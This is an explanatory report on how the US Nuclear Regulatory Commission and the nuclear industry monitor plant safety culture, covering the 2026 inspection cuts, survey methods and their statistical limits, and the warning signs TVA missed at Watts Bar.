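Inspectors grade each significant fault in a company's performance by colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. Where the NRC can calculate the risk to the reactor, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly probability of damage to the core. An increase below one in a million is Green. White goes up to one in 100,000 and Yellow to one in 10,000, and anything higher is Red. The NRC rated the Davis-Besse corrosion Red in May 2003, more than a year after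 the company found the hole (NRC, 2004).

Plants also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which receive colours too. The NRC enters the colours in its Action Matrix, a chart whose columns determine how it responds:

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | What happens about safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results | Baseline programme | Inspectors routinely check whether staff feel free to raise concerns |
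| 2 | White results | Procedure 95001 | Inspectors check that the company considered safety culture when it looked for the causes |
| 3 | A Yellow result or, until the 2026 changes, several Whites | Procedure 95002 | Inspectors decide for themselves whether weak safety culture contributed; if the company missed it, the NRC may request an independent assessment |
| 4 | A Red result, several Yellows, or serious problems that persist | Procedure 95003 | The company commissions an assessment by a third party; the NRC evaluates it and carries out its own |
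| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Whatever the NRC orders | The plant stays shut until the NRC is satisfied |

A plant can also draw the NRC's attention by accumulating small faults. Inspectors have labelled findings with a cross-cutting aspect, the working habit that contributed most to the fault, such as poor use of procedures or a failure to question assumptions. Each aspect belongs to one of three cross-cutting areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and the safety-conscious work environment. If enough findings within a year share an aspect, the NRC identifies a cross-cutting theme. If the theme persists, the NRC can ask the company for a safety culture assessment, even if every finding was Green.

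The Commission loosened several of these triggers in January 2026, as its secretary recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). Several White results together no longer put a plant in Column 3. A White finding that the company identified itself no longer counts in the matrix, though inspectors still follow it up. This second change rewards companies for finding their own faults. With both changes, fewer plants will reach Column 3, where inspectors must judge for themselves whether safety culture contributed. Inspectors will also classify findings only by cross-cutting area, such as "human performance", and not by specific aspect, which gives a company much less idea of what to fix. The Commission also told the staff to reconsider how many findings should make a theme.

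### When the NRC carries out its own assessment

The NRC does its own assessment under 95003 whatever the company's third-party report finds, and it uses that report to decide where to look hardest. Under its April 2025 guidance, assessors check the report for departments, levels of management or safety culture traits with poor results. They also collect assessments from the past five years, at least a year of allegations, minutes of management meetings, a sample of staff appraisals and documents on how the company sets managers' pay and bonuses.

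The assessors then hold interviews and focus groups, carry out structured observations of people at work, and study how the plant handled particular events. The NRC does not require a new questionnaire, so the third party's survey may be the only recent one that reached most of the workforce. The guidance has a separate appendix on evaluating surveys.

At least two assessors, working independently, must examine each trait using at least two methods. The NRC considers a conclusion valid if different methods support it, and reliable if different assessors reach it. Low morale does not count against a plant unless it significantly weakens safety culture. The NRC is most concerned if senior managers' conduct conflicts with a good safety culture, if most departments show weaknesses, or if a single critical department, such as operations or maintenance, is weak in several respects. The last condition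 avoids the problem that averages caused at Davis-Besse, because a good score for the whole site cannot offset weaknesses among the operators.

Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant owned by Entergy, went through a 95003 inspection in 2016. In 2013 a temporary hoist there had collapsed and dropped a generator component weighing more than 500 tons, killing a worker. Inspectors later found gaps in the plant's flood protection. The NRC rated both problems Yellow and moved the plant to Column 4 in 2015. After the inspection, Entergy committed to a recovery plan that covered safety culture as well as equipment, and the plant returned to Column 1 in 2018. The process was thorough but slow, and the inspection came nearly three years after the accident. The routine checks in Column 1 are supposed to find problems sooner, but the NRC has now cut them back.

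### The inspection cuts of 2026

In March 2026 the Commission approved a baseline programme with 38 percent fewer hours of direct inspection. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports a cut from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The NRC bases such estimates on a site with two reactors. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety.

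King (2026), the head of the NRC's staff, gave the reasons in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Congress had asked for a more efficient inspection programme in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 had directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. King argued that plants had also become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns had roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Findings worse than Green had been about 70 percent less frequent since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed how it graded security findings.

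The cuts included the two-yearly team inspection of each plant's corrective action program, during which the NRC routinely reviewed the work environment. Under King's plan, resident inspectors, the NRC staff stationed at each plant, take over the inspection's work. They continue to monitor the work environment through either their daily checks or a more detailed annual sample. If signs of trouble emerge from their monitoring or the allegations program, the regional office can send a team to examine the corrective action program or carry out the follow-up inspection under Procedure 93100.

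The NRC therefore kept the review but no longer guaranteed that a visiting team would do it every two years. Because the plan allows daily checks instead of the annual sample, a plant could go years without a detailed look at its work environment unless something else raised concern.

King defended the change by citing ten years of results. Inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure for problem identification and resolution, more than under any other. Only 12 were White, and none of those came from the team inspections. Although these results are a reasonable test of how well the teams spotted serious equipment problems or neglected repairs, they are a poor way to judge the teams' interviews about the work environment, because fear among staff breaks no rule and inspectors may therefore have no finding to record.

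The old inspection was not a dependable safeguard either. At Saint Lucie in 2024, the routine inspectors interviewed nobody from operations and missed the chilled department. Resident inspectors may do better, since they see the same people every day. But they will also be helping with engineering, security and emergency preparedness inspections, and some of their offices are understaffed. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

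King's own list of disadvantages included the risks that inspectors would miss hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of declining performance. He also acknowledged a side effect of another change in the package, which raises the threshold for recording a Green finding. Inspectors will now generally record a fault only if it had an actual effect, for instance on the plant's stability or on a safety system. With fewer findings, the NRC will have less material for identifying cross-cutting themes, unless it lowers the number of findings needed. A plant where one bad habit causes many small lapses could therefore escape notice for longer.

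The NRC's Region III office, which oversees Davis-Besse, formally declined to concur with the paper. Its objection concerned the new threshold for findings, but the NRC withheld the text of the objection and management's answer. NRC staff plan to review the effects of the whole package by December 2028.

In Congress, the objections have come from Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the panels that fund the NRC. In a letter the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, they questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its changes on safety and independent oversight. They requested every staff objection to the reforms and management's response, and asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

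## The industry's own monitoring process and the questionnaires it uses

With fewer NRC inspection hours, more depends on how well plants monitor themselves. Most of the surveys described so far came from plant owners or their consultants, and in August 2004 the Commission told its own staff not to survey plant employees. According to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), an internal NRC study, the commissioners wanted inspectors to rely on their observations and the agency's existing indicators. They also rejected a proposal to work with the industry on a process for assessing safety culture.

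Four plants volunteered to test a monitoring process that the nuclear industry had built, and NRC staff observed some of their meetings, according to NRC's *NEI 09-07 Fostering a Strong Safety Culture* (2010). On 16 December 2010 the industry adopted the two main parts of the process, a monitoring panel and a review by senior managers, for every US nuclear power plant.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes the process as guideline NEI 09-07. Volunteers from the owners of Davis-Besse (FirstEnergy), Watts Bar (TVA) and Arkansas Nuclear One (Entergy) helped revise it as *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014). Industry representatives told the NRC in November 2017 that most sites still used this revision.

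### How the panel and the senior managers work

Each plant chooses what evidence to collect. NEI suggests four groups of inputs:

- entries in the corrective action program, especially anonymous or angry ones and those that doubt managers' ability to fix old problems
- other sources rich in signs of trouble, such as letters from regulators and earlier safety culture assessments
- sources with fewer such signs, including quality audits, deferred maintenance and staffing figures
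- sensitive information about the workforce, such as allegations to the NRC, grievances, disciplinary trends and employee concerns

The nuclear safety culture monitoring panel consists mainly of middle managers who run the programs that supply this evidence, usually including the employee concerns manager. The panel meets three or four times a year, after support staff have sorted the material under standard headings. Members look for patterns that no single report would reveal, and the chair records any dissent. NEI relays advice from existing panels to plot 18 months of data and watch the direction of the trend rather than set a pass mark.

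The panel sends a written report to the site leadership team, which includes the site vice president, the plant manager and the heads of the main departments. This team meets at least twice a year to judge the plant's safety culture. It decides what to do, names someone responsible for each action and tells the workforce about the results.

Some evidence may not reach the panel. NEI warns that allegations and workforce disputes may be too confidential for it, and leaves them to senior management. This protects people's identities, but the best evidence of fear may then go only to the managers who caused it. This arrangement would have been little help at Saint Lucie, where senior managers had created a chilled work environment in the operations department.

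The first version of the guideline produced too much data and too little discussion, so NEI made the 2014 revision more flexible and tried to reduce the workload. A plant may now merge the panel's meeting with the senior managers' meeting, or let each department monitor its own culture. If departments monitor themselves, a coordinator drafts each department's contribution and the department head has to agree to it, so the contribution is unlikely to reveal that staff fear their department head.

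NEI does not ask plants to routinely send the NRC their panel reports or survey results. The reports go to the company's own safety review board, which includes outside views. At the plant, NRC inspectors can examine the process and its results, and can read evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's body for evaluating its own plants. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should check the methods, data and independence of a company's safety culture assessment if the plant is already under extra inspection. The Commission has now ended the team inspection held every two years, which was one of the main occasions for looking at the panel's work.

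### The ten traits

Panels, assessors and inspectors sort their evidence under ten traits. INPO had published eight principles of safety culture in 2004, while the NRC used its own list of components and aspects, so a plant and its inspectors could describe the same weakness in different words. The two sides and members of the public agreed on a common vocabulary at workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. The NRC published it in March 2014 as NUREG-2165. What is Nuclear's *Traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture* (2022) lists the ten under INPO's names, which differ slightly from the NRC's:

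- **Leadership safety values and actions** (INPO: leadership accountability): leaders show through their decisions and conduct that safety comes first.
- **Problem identification and resolution:** staff find, evaluate and fix problems promptly.
- **Personal accountability:** everyone takes responsibility for safety.
- **Work processes:** the plant plans and controls work so as to keep it safe.
- **Continuous learning:** people look for ways to improve safety and use them.
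- **Environment for raising concerns:** this is the safety-conscious work environment under another name.
- **Effective safety communication:** safety remains the focus when people exchange information.
- **Respectful work environment:** people trust and respect one another.
- **Questioning attitude:** staff challenge assumptions and investigate anything odd.
- **Decision-making:** decisions that affect safety are systematic and thorough.

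A panel that rates all ten traits may give the environment for raising concerns no more attention than any of the others.

### The assessment every two years

After Davis-Besse, INPO told plants to assess their safety culture at least every two years. An assessment usually combines a survey, interviews and observation of work. INPO also evaluates each plant about every other year, ideally in the years between assessments, so that someone looks at its safety culture almost every year. NEI compares each assessment to a snapshot, and the panel is supposed to notice changes that happen between assessments.

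The Industry Joint Initiative's *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Process Manual* (2009) gives sensible advice on interviewing. Interviewers should ask open questions, never leading ones, and keep asking for examples, without names, until they get a concrete one. If a supervisor turns up in a group with their own staff, one interviewer should take the smaller party elsewhere. But the assessors work in pairs, generally one from the plant and one from outside, so a worker who is afraid of management usually has to confide in someone who works for the same company.

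### Who owns the questionnaires

A plant can hire a consultant or use an industry body to survey its staff. Synergy, a consulting firm, reports a plant's results as percentiles that rank it against others in the industry. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of power companies that share services, surveys staff before a team spends a week at the plant. The alliance calls its method the "gold-standard" of the industry.

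The Utility Service Alliance also used a more general questionnaire, the Organizational Culture Inventory, for its *Nuclear Plant Optimal Culture Report* (2004). Human Synergistics owns the inventory and forbids anyone to reproduce its items without written permission. Restrictions like this make it hard for outsiders to judge the wording or to compare plants that used different questionnaires.

More is public about INPO's survey, because two NRC researchers analysed the answers with a colleague from INPO, which owns the data. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe a questionnaire on which staff rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or answer that they do not know. The final version has 60 statements on nine topics:

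| Topic | Statements | Average score | Example, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 20 | 5.07 | The plant routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | 5.81 | I am not afraid to tell my supervisor about my mistakes |
| Decision-making | 5 | 5.98 | Decisions here are cautious about nuclear safety |
| Supervisors' responsibility for safety | 6 | 5.63 | My supervisor is usually available when I have a problem |
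| Questioning attitude | 6 | 5.93 | Staff promptly report conditions that can affect safety |
| Safety communication | 7 | 5.78 | I hear about safety issues that affect my job |
| Personal responsibility for safety | 3 | 6.54 | Raising safety concerns is my responsibility |
| Priority of safety | 4 | 5.98 | Safety comes before production goals |
| Quality of training | 3 | 5.75 | Training gives me the knowledge I need |

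The overall average was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Staff gave their lowest scores to managers and their highest to themselves. Nearly everyone agreed strongly with the three statements about their own responsibility for safety, so those answers reveal little about a plant.

### Why a percentile can mislead

A plant's average score summarizes its staff's answers, and its percentile shows how that average compares with other plants' averages. In this invented example, Plant A and ten other plants use a 7-point scale. The other plants' averages are spaced evenly across the range shown, and Plant A's percentile is the share of those averages that fall below its own.

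| Year | Plant A's average | Range of the other ten | Plants that A beats | A's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.62 | 5.40 to 5.85 | 5 | 50th |
| 2 | 5.62 | 5.55 to 6.00 | 2 | 20th |
| 3 | 5.42 | 5.00 to 5.45 | 9 | 90th |

In year 2, Plant A's percentile drops sharply even though its staff gave the same answers as before. In year 3, its staff give their least positive answers yet, but the plant ranks near the top because answers at the other plants have worsened more. A manager who saw only the percentiles would worry in year 2 and miss the decline in year 3.

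The percentile is still useful because people tend to agree with favourable statements about their workplace, so an average of 5.4 may look good even when nearly every other plant scored higher. A plant needs both the average and the percentile for each department. If 60 operators in a workforce of 800 averaged 4.0 and everyone else averaged 5.84, the plant as a whole would average 5.70, which is above INPO's industry average.

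### The INPO survey of 2010

INPO wanted to know whether its questionnaire measured anything that mattered to safety. Between 14 June and 11 August 2010, it invited about 100 randomly chosen employees and long-term contractors at each site to answer 110 statements online. Of the 6,333 people invited, 3,031 (48 percent) responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The usable answers came from 63 sites, 97 percent of the US total. INPO asked senior managers to announce the survey and encourage people to take part, and it sent reminders until a site had at least 30 respondents.

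The researchers split the answers randomly into two halves. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, on one half and arrived at the nine topics. They then dropped 50 statements that were confusing, repetitive or weakly related to the rest, and checked that the remaining 60 fitted the same nine topics in the other half. The topics still overlap heavily. A plant's score for management commitment correlated at 0.98 with its score for the whole survey, so in practice the overall score is close to a rating of management.

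Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives eight of the measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a negative figure means that plants with better survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a result that would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if there were no real relationship.

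| Measure of plant performance | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2010 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.29* | −0.31* |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.16 | −0.38* |
| Findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Column in the NRC's Action Matrix | −0.23 | −0.30* | −0.31* | −0.24 |
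| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | −0.22 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.37* | −0.16 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

These are moderate relationships. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so −0.37 means survey scores account for about 14 percent of the differences between plants in unplanned shutdowns. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the pattern. The study reports 220 correlations, counting each topic separately. About 11 should have passed the 5 percent test by chance, and more than 90 did, though many of those repeat the same information because the topics overlap.

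Willingness to raise concerns, the topic closest to a safety-conscious work environment, was significantly related to only three of the 11 measures in each year, compared with six and then seven for the full survey. Questioning attitude was the topic most strongly correlated with allegations, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48.

The researchers also used all nine topics together to predict each measure. The topics accounted for 52 percent of the variation in allegations in 2010 and 48 percent in 2011. Those figures overstate the survey's predictive power, because nine predictors will account for some of the variation among 63 plants by chance. The standard correction for this lowers them to 43 and 39 percent. Allegations also partly measure staff confidence, so predicting them is a weaker test of the survey than predicting shutdowns would be. The nine topics together did not predict most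 of the other 2011 measures to a statistically significant degree.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

The study is good evidence that the questionnaire measures something real about plants. Nearly every US site took part, and INPO, not the sites, chose whom to invite. The records of shutdowns and water chemistry do not depend on what employees think of their managers.

The study does not establish that a better safety culture makes a plant safer. Some of the 2010 shutdowns happened before staff answered the survey, and employees who had just been through a bad few months may have rated their managers lower as a result. The 2011 results avoid this problem because they came after the survey, but they are not adjusted for performance in 2010. A plant with old equipment or a tight budget could have had unhappy staff and frequent breakdowns in both years without one causing the other.

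Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show causation, and call for repeated surveys over several years. INPO had surveyed each plant only once, so their study could not show whether any plant's safety culture had improved. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) nevertheless cite it, among other studies, as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does.

The study also doesn't justify ranking plants by how willing their staff are to speak up. Its published statistics imply that only about 2 percent of the variation in answers on that topic was between plants, and the rest was between people at the same plant. With an average of 46 respondents per site, roughly half of the apparent difference between plants would be sampling error. The survey was even less suited to finding a chilled department. Only about 16 percent of respondents worked in operations, for example,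 or around seven people at a typical site. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, an older study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported a related problem at a single plant, where a scale designed to measure safety culture failed to distinguish between groups that the researchers expected to differ.

Morrow and colleagues also point out that nobody has established what score counts as healthy, and that a survey alone is not a full assessment.

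Serious accidents are too rare for a study like this to test whether survey scores predict them. At a 2010 meeting of an NRC advisory committee, committee member Harold Ray argued that a company could display all the traits and still be vulnerable to a disaster. He was almost certain that the companies involved in that year's Gulf of Mexico oil spill could have produced plenty of evidence of a good safety culture. Ray wanted the NRC to name the practices that lead to disasters as well as the traits that are supposed to prevent them.

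### Later evidence

The NRC's 2023 review tested the link between culture and performance again, using 15 years of inspection data instead of a survey. McKenna reports on plants in Column 1 of the Action Matrix, where the NRC applies only routine oversight. If inspectors attributed at least 14 findings in a year to weaknesses in human performance, the plant had a 42 percent chance of moving to a column with closer oversight the next year, compared with 18 percent for other plants. For plants with six or more findings about identifying and fixing problems, the chance was 43 percent, compared with 17 percent for plants with fewer.

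This has the advantage of following plants over time, but inspectors supplied both the warning signs and most of the later results. An inspector who already distrusts a plant may look harder for problems there the following year. The warning signs are also becoming rarer. Minor findings fell by almost 75 percent between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC changed how it screened them, and the higher threshold approved in 2026 will reduce them further.

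Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), commissioned researchers at the University of Manchester to develop a questionnaire that all the country's nuclear companies could use to measure their safety culture and compare results. The researchers finished in 2023, and ONR has since issued *A practical guide for enhancing safety culture* to help companies use the questionnaire. A common questionnaire avoids the difficulty, found in the United States, of comparing results from rival questionnaires.

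### Should the industry run this itself?

The industry's case for its process starts with the NRC's 2011 policy statement, which leaves companies responsible for monitoring their organisation's values. NEI argues that the most valuable insights come from frank discussion among a plant's senior managers, who would probably be less frank if the minutes went straight to the regulator. A June 2009 draft of the guideline in the NRC's files also stresses that outsiders, including INPO, the company's review board and the NRC, check the process. NRC staff reviewed the industry's monitoring in 2018 and found it effective.

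Critics object that all of this is voluntary. *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, mocked the NRC for declaring a positive safety culture important without requiring anyone to have one. The guideline is very loose, allowing a plant to choose its own evidence and replace the panel with something else. At the end of the process, senior managers judge a culture that they did more than anyone else to create. An outside assessor can correct for that, but usually also works for the company.

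Events at Arkansas Nuclear One support the critics. About five years after the industry adopted its process, Entergy concluded that the plant "did not have an adequate explicit management focus on safety culture", and that this had kept its leaders from recognising the decline. By then the plant was already in Column 4. At Watts Bar, too, surveys had shown warning signs for years before the NRC stepped in.

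The NRC's record on early action is not much better. McKenna's team judged the NRC's oversight of safety culture highly effective for plants in Column 4 but only partially effective for those in Columns 1 and 2, where nearly all plants are. Five plants had reached Column 4 or an equivalent special regime since 2006, and the NRC's failure to prompt early action had contributed to this in every case the team reviewed. These findings weaken the industry's argument that the regulator serves as a backstop.

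The team proposed, among other things, that the NRC assess safety culture at every plant every two or three years, with four or five people on site for a week. It estimated that each assessment would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. The Commission had rejected routine assessments in 2004 and would have had to reverse that decision to adopt the proposal. Instead, it cut the routine inspection programme in 2026.

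## Watts Bar before the letter: seven years of survey warnings, 2009 to 2016

TVA, the federally owned power company, runs three nuclear plants: Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee, and Browns Ferry in Alabama. The consulting firm Synergy surveyed TVA's nuclear staff in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and the results at Watts Bar got worse each time. The NRC issued its chilling effect letter about the plant in March 2016.

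TVA's inspector general, who investigates the authority independently of its management, hired NTD Consulting Group, a firm of nuclear industry veterans, to review those years. The inspector general published NTD's findings in April 2017 as part of *Request for Final Action*. NTD read more than 400 interviews conducted by the inspector general's investigators, along with survey results, meeting minutes and TVA's own investigations, but conducted no interviews itself.

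### Two retaliation cases and an order for three plants

TVA had to survey its staff because of two cases at Browns Ferry, which NRC (2009) summarised when it settled them. A contractor lost his job in June 2005, apparently in part because he had accused his manager of being "too close to the line organization" to do independent work. In 2008 TVA demoted a foreman to mechanic, apparently because he had asked why managers did not order fitness-for-duty tests for two people involved in an altercation.

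TVA chose mediation. The NRC agreed not to issue a violation notice or a fine, and on 22 December 2009 it issued a confirmatory order covering all three plants. Under NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009), TVA had to:

- set up a process within 90 days for reviewing dismissals, demotions and other adverse employment actions before taking them
- carry out two independent safety culture surveys by the end of 2013, about two years apart and comparable with one from February 2009
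- compare the results with those of earlier surveys, and make them available to the NRC along with its planned corrective actions
- analyse trends in the work environment about every quarter until the end of 2013

Reviewers of employment actions had to consider whether staff might see even a legitimate action as retaliation. This duty had no end date, but the duty to run surveys expired in 2013. The order set no standard for the survey results, so TVA could comply by measuring a decline accurately and writing a plan, whether or not the plan worked.

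TVA had already given out booklets, posters and pens with the slogan "Speak Up For Safety". Its employee concerns staff interviewed about 50 people per site each quarter, which TVA called "pulsing". But TVA Office of the Inspector General (2018) concluded that TVA had no formal process for carrying out NRC orders and had made nobody accountable for the continuing parts of this one.

### What TVA learned at Browns Ferry

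In May 2011 the NRC moved Browns Ferry's first reactor into Column 4 of the Action Matrix because of a Red finding over a failed valve in a cooling system. In the first half of 2012, the plant's corrective action program logged 53 reports that staff classed as work environment issues. TVA opened another report to examine the possible trend and rated it low in significance.

That June, interviews from the Column 4 inspection and Synergy's survey results both indicated that some staff were reluctant to tell supervisors about nuclear safety issues, and that managers were poor at recognising the early signs of a chilled environment. TVA concluded from its own analysis that managers had not earned employees' trust, and that employees did not regard the employee concerns staff as competent or trustworthy.

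TVA also investigated why its internal oversight had missed the plant's decline. The resulting analysis, dated February 2013, cited an outside audit in August 2012 that had found similar weaknesses in oversight at Watts Bar. TVA therefore had reason, before the 2013 survey, to doubt that it could rely on its internal oversight to detect problems there.

### The 2013 survey

Synergy's 2009 and 2011 surveys at Watts Bar had already picked up mistrust and evidence of intimidation. The 2013 results, which TVA received in January 2014, were worse. The table shows how the three plants ranked against the rest of the industry, where NTD gives a ranking:

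| Subject | Watts Bar | Sequoyah | Browns Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety culture | Bottom tenth | Bottom quarter | Second quarter |
| Safety-conscious work environment | Bottom tenth | Bottom quarter | – |
| Early signs of a chilled work environment | Bottom tenth | Bottom quarter | – |
| Safety values, behaviours and practices | Bottom tenth | Low in the third quarter | Second quarter |
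| Employee concerns program | Bottom quarter | Bottom quarter | Second quarter |
| General culture and work environment | Bottom quarter | – | Top quarter |
| Leadership, management and supervision | Bottom quarter | – | Top quarter |

Watts Bar fell in rank, and its ratings for trust and mutual respect were also notably lower than in 2011. NTD did not publish the underlying scores, so it is unclear how far the ratings fell.

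Browns Ferry, the site of both retaliation cases and the Red finding, now had the best results of the three plants. The ranking suggests that something had helped there, possibly the NRC's close attention. NTD could not tell which of TVA's many corrective actions had helped at any of the plants.

Watts Bar staff wrote 1,203 comments, an unusually high number, and 82 percent were negative. People with complaints are more likely to write comments, so this does not mean that 82 percent of the staff were unhappy. Only 52 comments dealt directly with the work environment for raising concerns, including 14 about retaliation and 11 about fear of it. Another 120 or so, nearly all negative, were about workload, the condition of equipment and a lack of resources.

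The most useful finding for TVA was that particular managers, some of them senior, were harming the work environment in particular departments. Staff at Watts Bar also rated their leaders lower than staff at the other two plants rated theirs. TVA therefore knew roughly which departments and what level of the organisation to examine.

### A plan that stopped below senior management

In early 2014, TVA wrote a remediation plan that dealt in part with suspected chilled work environments. Investigators were to survey the affected departments, look for early signs even where they could not substantiate a complaint, and make sure confirmed cases were corrected. TVA's lawyers were to give the employee concerns staff refresher training on what a chilled work environment is.

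NTD called the plan comprehensive and well done, except that it was aimed at first-line supervisors and the people below them. It left out the senior managers staff had complained about. NTD reviewed TVA's corrective actions for safety culture problems back to 2008 and found none directed at anyone at director level or above.

TVA also tended to rely on existing plans when it found new problems. In mid-2012 it issued policy statements, created a senior post for safety culture and wrote new procedures. In 2013, when its flood protection plans for Watts Bar and Sequoyah proved inadequate, TVA's analysts identified several weaknesses in safety culture and decided that the 2012 measures were already dealing with them. TVA used the same reasoning two years later, after finding faults in its fire protection program at Watts Bar.

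In interviews by the employee concerns staff in the second half of 2014, only 66 percent of Watts Bar employees felt that they could raise concerns without fear of harassment or retaliation. A plan made up of policies and training can still look successful on paper, because these are easy to complete and record.

### The change of survey firm

In 2015 TVA commissioned an employee engagement survey from a different firm, the Gelfond Group. The survey's nuclear safety culture section included what was described as an industry comparison, but gave no industry norm for the ten traits scored. Gelfond had no earlier data on TVA or the nuclear industry. NTD asked the firm about its experience in the field and how it linked survey results to nuclear safety, but received no references.

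TVA nevertheless cited the survey as evidence that its safety culture had improved and was better than the industry norm. Neither claim had much support. TVA needed an earlier result from a comparable questionnaire to show improvement, and results from other companies' plants to show that it was above the norm. The survey results did allow a comparison of TVA's own three sites, and Watts Bar did clearly worse on safety culture than the other two.

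NTD could not find out why TVA had dropped Synergy. The change did not violate the 2009 order, which had required comparable surveys only until the end of 2013. But it came just after the worst result in the series, and without comparable results TVA could no longer tell whether its remediation plan was working.

### Pressure over survey answers and investigations

One manager told the inspector general's investigators that a senior leader called managers in after a survey's results and comments came out. The manager said the leader told him to discipline a subordinate for not controlling his people and letting them answer as they had. The leader also wanted a low leadership rating for a department manager who "did not manage the responses to the survey".

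This is one person's account, and NTD does not identify the survey or say whether TVA disciplined anyone. If the account is accurate, it also casts doubt on later results, because a supervisor whose appraisal depends on good answers has a reason to coach staff. That reason remains even when individual answers are confidential, since everyone knows who runs a department with low scores.

Managers can reasonably be held accountable for poor survey scores, as they were at Millstone, where leaders had to change how they led. But the leader at Watts Bar reportedly wanted supervisors to change what their staff wrote.

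TVA's managers also influenced the plant's formal investigations. In 2015 a team examined why the instructions for safely shutting down Watts Bar's first reactor during a fire were unreliable, and why the plant had taken so long to recognise this. The team's first draft blamed the safety culture, and an outside expert agreed. According to NTD, senior managers told him that this conclusion would "reflect badly on senior management".

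The final report blamed "organizational behaviors" instead. The June version had included a plan to change the behaviour of the site's leadership team, but the site vice president had the plan removed before the final version in October. TVA was then trying to bring a second reactor at Watts Bar into service. A member of the investigation team said that three senior leaders feared the NRC would not license the reactor if the report identified a safety culture problem.

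A recent member of the leadership team told investigators that "we heavily managed the results of root causes". TVA's root cause investigations were supposed to explain the survey findings, but the managers whose conduct was in question could edit the explanation.

### Why the internal checks missed it

Watts Bar's nuclear safety culture monitoring panel gave no sign in its August and November 2015 reports that members knew of any problem with the work environment. NRC inspectors later read the panel's minutes from 2014 onwards and found that the panel had marked leadership as needing improvement only twice, each time because an outside body had raised the issue. The panel also lacked clear criteria for deciding whether the plant met safety culture standards. NTD's evidence suggests that managers on the panel would have had to criticise more senior managers with little to back them up.

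The Nuclear Safety Review Board, which oversees TVA's plants for senior executives, examined Watts Bar's safety culture more closely in 2012 than in 2015. In July 2012 its members interviewed staff about safety culture and reviewed the results of the pulsing interviews. By 2015 they relied on the plant's records. That August they reported that the operations department was performing well and improving. In December they noted that operators' standards had slipped and suspected deeper causes, but found no trend that indicated a safety culture problem. They attributed the high number of employee concerns to construction of the second reactor.

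The quality assurance department noticed one possible early sign of a chilled environment but treated it as an isolated case. It had not audited the employee concerns program since 2013. No one from outside TVA had audited the department at Watts Bar since 2012, because TVA rotated those audits among its three plants.

The employee concerns program had lost the trust of many workers. They doubted that it was independent of senior management, and some said they would go to the inspector general instead. From 2013 to mid-2016, the program formally investigated 30 concerns about the operating reactor, while people on site took 34 allegations to the NRC.

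The panel and the board both relied heavily on records from the corrective action and employee concerns programs, which staff tend to avoid when they are afraid. The board might have discovered the fear by interviewing staff, as it had done three years earlier.

The NRC could probably also have known of the bottom-tenth ranking by mid-2014, because the 2009 order entitled it to see the 2013 survey results within 60 days after TVA settled on corrective actions.

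### Schedule pressure and the startup of November 2015

From June 2015, Watts Bar's managers introduced a stricter discipline policy, a "zero-tolerance" initiative and a system for tracking rule violations. They were also preparing for a refuelling outage in the autumn. A reactor's owner loses electricity sales every day it is shut down, so managers plan these outages closely.

About 100 people attended an off-site meeting before the outage. One of them told investigators that a site leader asked whether anyone doubted they could finish in 30 days, and said that anyone who did should leave. He and others took this to mean leaving the company. He also heard an executive say that operators would no longer have a "pocket veto" and would have to follow the schedule. A supervisor at the meeting separately recalled the phrase.

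An operator's authority to stop and question a job is one of the plant's main safeguards. Senior reactor operators hold personal NRC licences and are responsible for directing what happens in the control room. Calling their objections a "pocket veto" treated a safety duty as an obstacle to the schedule.

Outside operations, a maintenance worker described a leader who routinely threatened to fire everyone and bring in Exelon, another nuclear company. A supervisor in another group said his manager had phoned to tell him he was fired because his report on a worker's mistake was "too soft". TVA did not dismiss him.

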